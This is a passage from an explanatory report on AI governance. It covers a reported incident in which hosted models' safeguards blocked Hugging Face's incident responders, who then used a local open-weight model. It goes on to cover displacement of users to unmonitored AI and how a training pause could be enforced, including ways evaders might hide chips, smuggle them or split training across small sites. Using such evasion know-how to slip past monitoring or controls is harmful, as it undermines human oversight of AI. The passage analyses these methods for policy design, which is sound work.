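According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's team first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. This meant sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data, and the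 credentials in it, inside the company.

In Commey's terms, Hugging Face had a very short wait for a substitute, because it already had the hardware and expertise to run a large open-weight model and Z.ai had published one the month before. A small hospital in the same position might have had neither the hardware nor the expertise. For a short time, the restrictions on commercial models hindered Hugging Face but not the intruders, who were using models that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

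This was one incident, and Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the providers or run a controlled comparison. The incident doesn't show how often hosted models refuse defenders, or how quickly a provider would have lifted the block if Hugging Face had asked. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before they need it.

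Commey suggests two ways to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare. The operators could keep a vetted model on their own systems, which doesn't require anyone to publish its weights. Or providers could offer an emergency mode that lifts some restrictions for a known responder working on a particular case in an isolated workspace with secure logs. This would suit organisations that can't afford the hardware to run their own model. But an attacker who has broken into a company may have stolen its passwords, so the provider would need some other way to confirm who was asking.

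### Users who move out of sight

Hugging Face switched to a model that no outside provider could monitor. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions push many others toward AI use that is harder to monitor. If people can't get a capable model through a legitimate service, some will use tools their employer prohibits, and others will turn to foreign providers or run models privately. The restriction may then leave the authorities knowing less about how people use AI without making that use much safer.

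The paper's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that many attackers do. It cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Most of those employees were presumably writing emails and summarising documents. The paper also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, but this is better evidence about companies and states than about terrorists.

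Blocking attackers from a hosted model increases the number who go uncaught only if the share who switch to an unmonitored model is larger than the share the provider would have missed. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted model and the provider would catch 30 of them. If a new rule turns all 100 away and 50 of them move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, the number who go uncaught falls from 70 to 50. If 80 move, it rises to 80.

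The displacement argument depends on how well providers' monitoring works, and providers don't know how many attackers they miss. If they miss most of them, the argument is weak, because the restriction removes little useful monitoring. Attackers who move may also have to settle for a weaker model, which makes displacement less harmful, though the gap in hacking skills between models has narrowed. When attackers leave, investigators lose the chance to ban their accounts and to learn about new methods by watching them work.

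*The Open Weight Paradox* recommends pairing restrictions with an approved alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. That could keep a university or a small business from turning to an unmonitored provider. It would do less to keep an attacker from doing so, because an attacker has a reason to avoid monitoring even when the service is free.

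## How a pause on training could be enforced

Restrictions on a finished model become much less effective once attackers find a substitute. A pause, an agreed or imposed halt to training models beyond a stated limit, is meant to stop anyone from making stronger substitutes. It would have to apply nearly everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Governments would therefore have to check that rivals they don't trust are complying, and most proposals for this depend on counting and watching AI chips.

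### Why enforcement aims at chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy algorithms and data and send them abroad unnoticed, but chips are physical objects that a government can withhold, and large data centres are easier to see than code. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier training requires compute, and that the amount used has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

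AI chips come from very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen plants could in principle count nearly every new AI chip, although China is building its own supply chain.

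Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts once servers and cooling are included.

The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still argues that it is a better trigger for a pause than tests of the model's abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of and a compute limit applies before the model exists.

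American export controls on chips use the same bottleneck for a narrower purpose. They limit who can buy leading chips but not what the buyers train, and they leave American companies free to train whatever they like. The United States also has some influence over chips already abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the country and estimate that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The US government could order those companies to enforce a training limit.

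### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. They have written the full text of a treaty to prevent this, for decades if necessary. It limits the number of operations (FLOP) used in training:

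| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was close to the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead chose a limit on training compute below which they expect models to be harmless, and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

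A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show officials the code and data, and use only approved methods. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if its abilities worried them.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or able to be trained with much less compute, because such research would gradually make the compute limits useless.

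### Registering chips and inspecting data centres

The draft requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared data centre. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Registration would work as follows:

1. Owners declare their clusters, and each government sends the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
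2. Officials compare the declarations with sales records and interview people who build and maintain data centres.
3. Chips from small clusters move to monitored sites, where their owners can keep using them remotely.
4. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they can't monitor stops making AI chips.

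The treaty text gives governments 120 days to do this for existing clusters. However, according to the draft's appendix, officials would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 within 100 days, but would need two years to find the smallest.

Registration would start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Owners may also rent their chips to others, and Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that these deals are sometimes secret.

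A government looking for chips at home can demand sales records and search buildings, but it has fewer options abroad. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods a country can use without the other country's permission, including satellite images, informants, energy data and customs records. Confirming a suspicion usually requires sending inspectors into the site.

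The draft treaty requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would keep their own intelligence operations, which might still reveal a violation, but this veto is a serious gap in a treaty meant to reassure two rivals about each other.

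The number of inspections allowed would also be a political choice. In talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks argues that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

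### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are computing, because a pause on training would let companies keep running existing models for customers (inference). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that inference and continuing research appear to take up a growing share of spending on computing. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten's short summary of their paper, points out that permitting inference makes monitoring harder.

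Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Chips that train a model together must exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions, so connecting chips with slow cables can prevent large training runs while still allowing them to answer questions. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

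The most detailed assessment of what inspectors could verify comes from an Oxford-led group. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement:

| What the agreement covers | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
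| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause on training would restrict computation in data centres, and Harack and colleagues say in their Oxford report that states can't yet verify compliance with such a rule. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but the two groups have different requirements for verification. Scher and colleagues would accept giving foreign inspectors constant access to the chips, or shutting the chips down completely, which is much easier to check than whether they are being used only as permitted. Harack and colleagues want a method that armies and intelligence agencies could accept while using the same kind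 of chips for secret work.

Their method would let a country prove that it followed the rules without revealing what it computed:

1. Equipment in the country's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data without disclosing it.
2. The encrypted data goes to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitment and check it against the rules.
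4. Each country learns the result but doesn't see the other's data.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Devices in the network cables could also produce them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install these devices within months, though nobody has tried this at scale. New features inside the chips would take years, and rivals would struggle to trust them because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

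Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the hardware. With offline licensing, for example, a chip stops working when its licence expires, so a regulator could halt a data centre by not renewing its chips' licences. Chips already in use would need replacing or modifying first.

### Responding to a violation

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating sends a complaint, which the accused must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others promise not to treat this as aggression.

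The response would have to be quick because the treaty leaves most chips in place. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, a country that seized a monitored site with 100,000 such chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Sanctions usually take far longer to have any effect, and they failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Force would be faster, but a threat to bomb data centres is least believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and together hold most of the relevant chips.

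The draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a standard test from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay if

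chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to outweigh it on average. A penalty that large may deter a company that wants a slightly better product. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance may think no penalty outweighs that gain, unless it also believes the system would escape its control.

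### The 10,000-chip estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think governments could solve the first two even if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell considerably. They expect enforcement to fail at the third, because hidden chips get much harder to find as clusters get smaller.

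They estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal it. The figure comes mainly from the cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
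| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have one. A cluster of 100 chips, however, fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance from outside.

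Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Electricity records can help, but many other places, including factories and cryptocurrency mines, also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

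However, a government that breaks a treaty will try to hide its chips, perhaps by putting them inside an existing factory and generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They get a rough upper bound from the number of chips nobody can trace, which might be about a million after a thorough search. The 10,000-chip figure is therefore more relevant to catching a careless company than a determined state.

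There are practical limits to hiding AI chips from inspectors. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) assumes that chips hidden at an industrial site would attract attention unless the site normally used at least five times as much power as the chips. By that rule, 10,000 chips would have to be hidden at a site that averages at least 50 megawatts, and inspectors could visit every such site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding chips underwater, but notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data center large enough to train a frontier model.

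### What a hidden cluster could train

The amount of training that 10,000 hidden chips could do follows from their speed, the share of it they use and the time they run. With the same assumptions as before, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is about a third of the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, which is 10^26 FLOP. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of the same size will produce a model that would take nine times as much compute with today's methods, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The building where it is trained will look the same from above.

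The estimate therefore holds only for a limited time. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days, it will take only 10,000 after about 2.1 years. If it now takes a million, governments have about 4.2 years before it takes only 10,000. Better chips shorten this time further, because satellites mostly detect cooling equipment, and a chip that does twice as much work per watt lets someone fit 20,000 H100-equivalents into a 10-megawatt site. Restrictions on research could slow both trends.

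How easily someone could secretly break a limit also depends on how high it is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed limits. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25 FLOP, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

| Limit | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
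|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 2,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 290,000 |

A limit of 10^27 operations is the easiest to enforce because breaking it would take 290,000 chips, which would be hard to hide, but it prevents a catastrophe only if models below it are safe. A limit of 10^24 leaves a wide margin of safety, but someone could break it with too few chips for satellites to find. The margin still helps, because someone who secretly used 290 chips and the methods of 2025 would produce a model weaker than DeepSeek-V3, and would need many more chips to train a dangerous one.

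Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the compute limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. This would keep the limit close to the same level of ability, but enforcers would have to look for smaller clusters each time.

### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it joined a treaty and intended to comply. But if it wanted to cheat, these chips would be the obvious ones to use because they lack honest sales records.

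A recent case suggests that inspectors can be fooled as well. In December 2026 American prosecutors charged a Chinese electronics executive over servers with Nvidia chips that went to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the executive was allegedly acting for the company Megaspeed. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the group allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left. If that is true, a treaty's inspectors would have to check that chips work and match their serial numbers, not just count boxes.

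Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same methods in four federal cases since 2025, in which shell companies and false paperwork helped move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. He also notes that the agency that polices exports has little money. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* stresses that technical checks can only detect violations, which somebody then has to investigate and punish.

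### Training spread over many sites

An evader could also divide a training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. Matching 10,000 chips in one place would take 625 sites with 16 chips each, assuming no loss of efficiency. The chips alone would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, which a state could easily afford. No site would be large enough to require registration under the treaty or to be visible from space.

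To prevent this, the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory at an unregistered site to 1,280 gigabytes, since chips with plenty of memory but modest speed could otherwise hold a large model while staying below the threshold. Rahman (2026), also at MIRI, modelled training on sites below the reporting threshold and recommends registration rules that cover both speed and memory.

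Running hundreds of secret sites creates other risks for the evader. It has to buy, install and repair equipment in every one of them, and any of the people involved might talk. Random inspections also work better against many sites than against one. Suppose that inspectors have a list of 5,000 possible hiding places and the evader uses 50 of them, or 1%. The chance of finding at least one in n visits is about 1 − 0.99^n:

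- 20 visits: 18%
- 100 visits: 63%
- 300 visits: 95%

If an evader put everything in one of 5,000 places, 300 visits would have only a 6% chance of finding it. A limit of 20 foreign inspections a year is therefore too low to catch a scattered network by chance, so governments would need good intelligence about where to look.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep distributed training secret if governments combined several detection methods. Harack and colleagues are more cautious and plan for a future in which distributed training is almost as efficient as training in one place, which would require governments to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

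### Models that already exist

A pause on new training runs would leave existing models in use, and developers could still improve some of them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with open weights. The draft lets people keep using these models but bans further training above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce.

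That seems optimistic. By their own assumptions about speed, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone could break this limit with a cluster too small to require registration. Further training can matter a great deal, as it did for GLM-5.3's hacking skills. People can also get more out of a model without training it, by using better prompts and tools. The technical body would watch for such improvements, but the treaty's limits on training would not stop them.

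A pause would also not remove copies of open weights already in circulation, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. It could prevent much stronger successors and give defenders time to fix the flaws that today's models can find, but it would not stop people from using today's models in attacks for which they are already good enough.

Scher and colleagues want to halt training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous even to run. If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, which is more invasive. Their rules on chips would give governments some control over the largest open models. Kimi K3's weights need more memory than the draft allows at an unregistered site, so people could run the full model only in a monitored data centre. They could still run the much smaller GLM-5.3 in a private office.

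## Whether research itself can be restricted

A pause on large training runs would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of smaller ones, so the treaty drafted at MIRI also restricts AI research. Governments have tried to restrict research before, with mixed results.

### How better algorithms undermine a training limit

The compute needed for a given ability falls steadily, but Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden drops. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual threefold gain per year. Another such drop could come with little warning. An approach quite different from today's might need so little compute that controls on chips would hardly matter.

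Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and cites estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times as efficient each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips and 100 days to train. If training became 625 times as efficient, 16 chips, the most that the draft treaty leaves unregistered, could train it in the same time. That gain would take about 5.9 years if efficiency tripled each year, but 19 months if it rose 60-fold each year.

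A limit on what models can do, regardless of their compute, would avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one on 30 November 2026. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But applying such a limit requires testing the model, so it can't cover a model that nobody knows about. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

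### The chips and people that research needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might slow research without any further rules. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one, based on the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips or fewer. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which 16 H100s could repeat in about 42 minutes at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

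These figures leave out failed experiments and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, so the true amounts are higher. The amounts were also growing, and if the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which would be easier to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Someone with a small secret cluster would therefore want to use a larger one too, and inspectors at monitored data centres could check training code for unfamiliar methods.

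Few people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI. Scher puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A government agency could keep track of that many people. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and an agency can't track them through job changes and moves abroad, as it could with people. If AI takes over most of the work, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a good model, but hardly any experts. According to Scher, however, close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

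### Voluntary silence

The mildest restriction is for researchers to agree to keep a result secret or postpone an experiment. Nobody enforces such an agreement. Anyone can see if a researcher breaks it by publishing in a journal, but not if they continue the work in private.

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and asked other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. From 1940, scientists in the United States held back several important papers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe one that reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. The American paper could have corrected their mistake, though nobody knows how much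 that would have changed the German programme.

Scientists had already published the discovery of fission before they stopped publishing on it, so every major power knew that a bomb might be possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. By then the US government had replaced the scientists' voluntary silence with official secrecy.

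Biologists paused some of their own research in 1974. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and some feared they might create a new disease by accident. The biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 recommended resuming the work under strict rules.

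Many scientists protested, but the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody could have verified this in the Soviet Union, which was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme. In the West, biologists discussed their plans openly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first alarm to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student, described a planned tumour virus experiment at a summer course. The instructor objected and she dropped it. Self-interest also helped, since researchers had feared that a public debate would bring crippling restrictions, as Berg later wrote in an account cited by *Trust in Science*.

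AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. This slows their rivals, but a company can still use its own discoveries to build a more dangerous model. Secrecy can therefore help keep a method from terrorists, but it isn't enough on its own to sustain a pause.

### Conditions on funding

Research funders can refuse to pay for dangerous work. They see grant applications, progress reports and published results, but they have little power over anyone who doesn't need their money.

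After Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for recombinant DNA in 1976. They required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous experiments. For some work, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its funding. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

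Commercial rivalry soon tested the rules. In 1977 a University of California group announced that it had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the group had admitted using bacteria not yet certified for such work, and that other scientists were asking how it had finished so quickly. A Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The breach created no hazard. Over the next few years, most biologists concluded from experience that the danger was small, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The history of science magazine *Distillations* recounts that James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

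In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked privately funded laboratories to pause such experiments voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review system.

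A dispute over one grant shows how much the NIH relied on what researchers told it. The NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, continue experiments on bat coronaviruses on the condition that it promptly report any altered virus that grew much better than the original. In 2021, after journalists and members of Congress had demanded records, the NIH said EcoHealth had reported a result late. EcoHealth denied this.

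Funding conditions would do much less to restrict AI research. Private companies pay for most frontier research, so a government that restricted its grants would mainly hinder universities. The government could also refuse to buy from companies that broke the rules, but a company might accept losing those sales if it expected to earn far more from a better model.

### Approval before an experiment

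The system that replaced the gain-of-function pause required experts to review the riskiest projects before the government funded them. But the funding agencies decided which projects to refer, and they referred only a handful in the first few years.

For AI, Scher suggests that organisations able to do prohibited research register their plans in advance. Automated screening could make this much faster than approving a drug trial. Inspectors could compare the plans with the code running on monitored chips, but they would miss unregistered experiments run elsewhere. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance.

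Reviewers would also have to guess where an idea might lead. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested the design mainly on translating between languages. A reviewer would have had little reason to block the work, though the transformer did more to advance general-purpose AI than almost any other design.

### Classification of findings

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, created it. The information stayed secret unless the government released it. Congress loosened the law in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, but the secrecy rule is still in force.

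This kind of secrecy has worked less well against states than against smaller groups. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the American bomb and passed its design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Investigators identified him only afterwards, from decoded Soviet messages. No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but secrecy is at most part of the reason, because a group that had the design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

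The US government can already order inventors to keep a patent application secret. An enforcer can also monitor journals and conferences, but not what researchers remember. Scher notes that secrets about AI algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect, and researchers regularly move between companies. In the United States, classifying private research would also be a prior restraint on speech, and Mark and Scher expect courts to apply Justice Stewart's strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

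### Bans on named lines of research

Only a ban aims to stop the research itself, regardless of who funds it or whether it is published. The draft treaty would prohibit research on more capable or efficient AI, on better AI chips and on training spread over many sites. Countries could not fund, teach or publish such research. The draft exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

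*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported its launch in September. The bill proposes up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It would ban a result instead of a list of methods, and a researcher may not know whether a new method will lead to such a system until someone has tried it.

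Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid legal risk. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would reduce the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to about 12%. The compute needed for a given capability would then take 21 years to fall tenfold, instead of 2.1. This estimate is very rough, and automated research could make it far too optimistic, but even a ban that some people violated could gain a lot of time.

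Scher lists 28 ways to support such a ban. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants, and automated tools could check the companies' code. Scher puts most hope in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The main model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme that pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But small secret data centres remain the hardest problem.

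The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. The convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system, partly because weapons programmes are hard to tell from legitimate biology. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague.

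In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end, though some governments suspect that part of it survived. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, and so have fewer potential defectors. The draft treaty does offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, unlike the convention.

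### What made earlier restrictions work

The precedents for restricting research differ in how many laboratories could do the work, whether scientists shared a fear of it, whether it needed materials that outsiders could see, and how long the restriction was meant to last.

| Restriction | Few laboratories | Shared fear | Visible materials | Short term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Yes | Yes, at first | No | 7 months |
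| Gain-of-function funding pause | Yes | Disputed | Partly | 3 years |
| Nuclear secrecy | Yes | Yes, in wartime | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons ban in the Soviet Union | No | No | No | No |
| Limits on AI research | Only at the frontier | Partly | Only for large experiments | Not under the draft treaty |

Four cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, but shared fear seems to have been important when nobody was checking compliance. AI researchers have some of this fear, and some of them were among the tens of thousands of people who signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Yet many biologists lost their fear of recombinant DNA within a few years, as companies began to see a market for it. AI companies already earn billions from better models, so they have a much stronger reason to decide that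 the danger is exaggerated.

The length of the pause matters just as much. Biologists had to wait seven months for a conference, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a one-year pause would need research limits much less, because governments could set the initial compute limit three times lower to offset the gain. If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, even a one-year pause would need research limits.

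### What research limits would cost

Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them better at refusing dangerous requests and also much more useful. A ban on every method that improved general-purpose AI could have stopped this one. The gain-of-function pause caused a similar problem. Scientists were adapting the MERS virus to mice so they could test vaccines and treatments, and the pause halted this work until the NIH granted exemptions.

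Scher also warns that governments could use monitoring of researchers for political repression, or suppress legitimate work through badly written rules. Small groups would find the rules hardest to meet. A large company can hire people to register experiments and deal with inspectors, but an academic who studies the flaws in that company's models may give up the work.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Keeping the American result on graphite from German physicists was useful, but safety researchers who couldn't read one another's work would also miss results that could correct their mistakes. Outsiders would also lose evidence about the restrictions. Barnett could estimate how much compute AI innovations need only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their methods in detail. Governments would need similar estimates to decide how fast to lower a limit on training, and if new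 methods were secret, outsiders couldn't check the officials' figures.

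## Which companies and governments would comply

A limit on AI training or research lasts only as long as the companies and governments that could break it choose to comply. Most of them have some reason to want a limit, but each would gain most if its rivals stopped while it carried on.

### A pause as a two-party game

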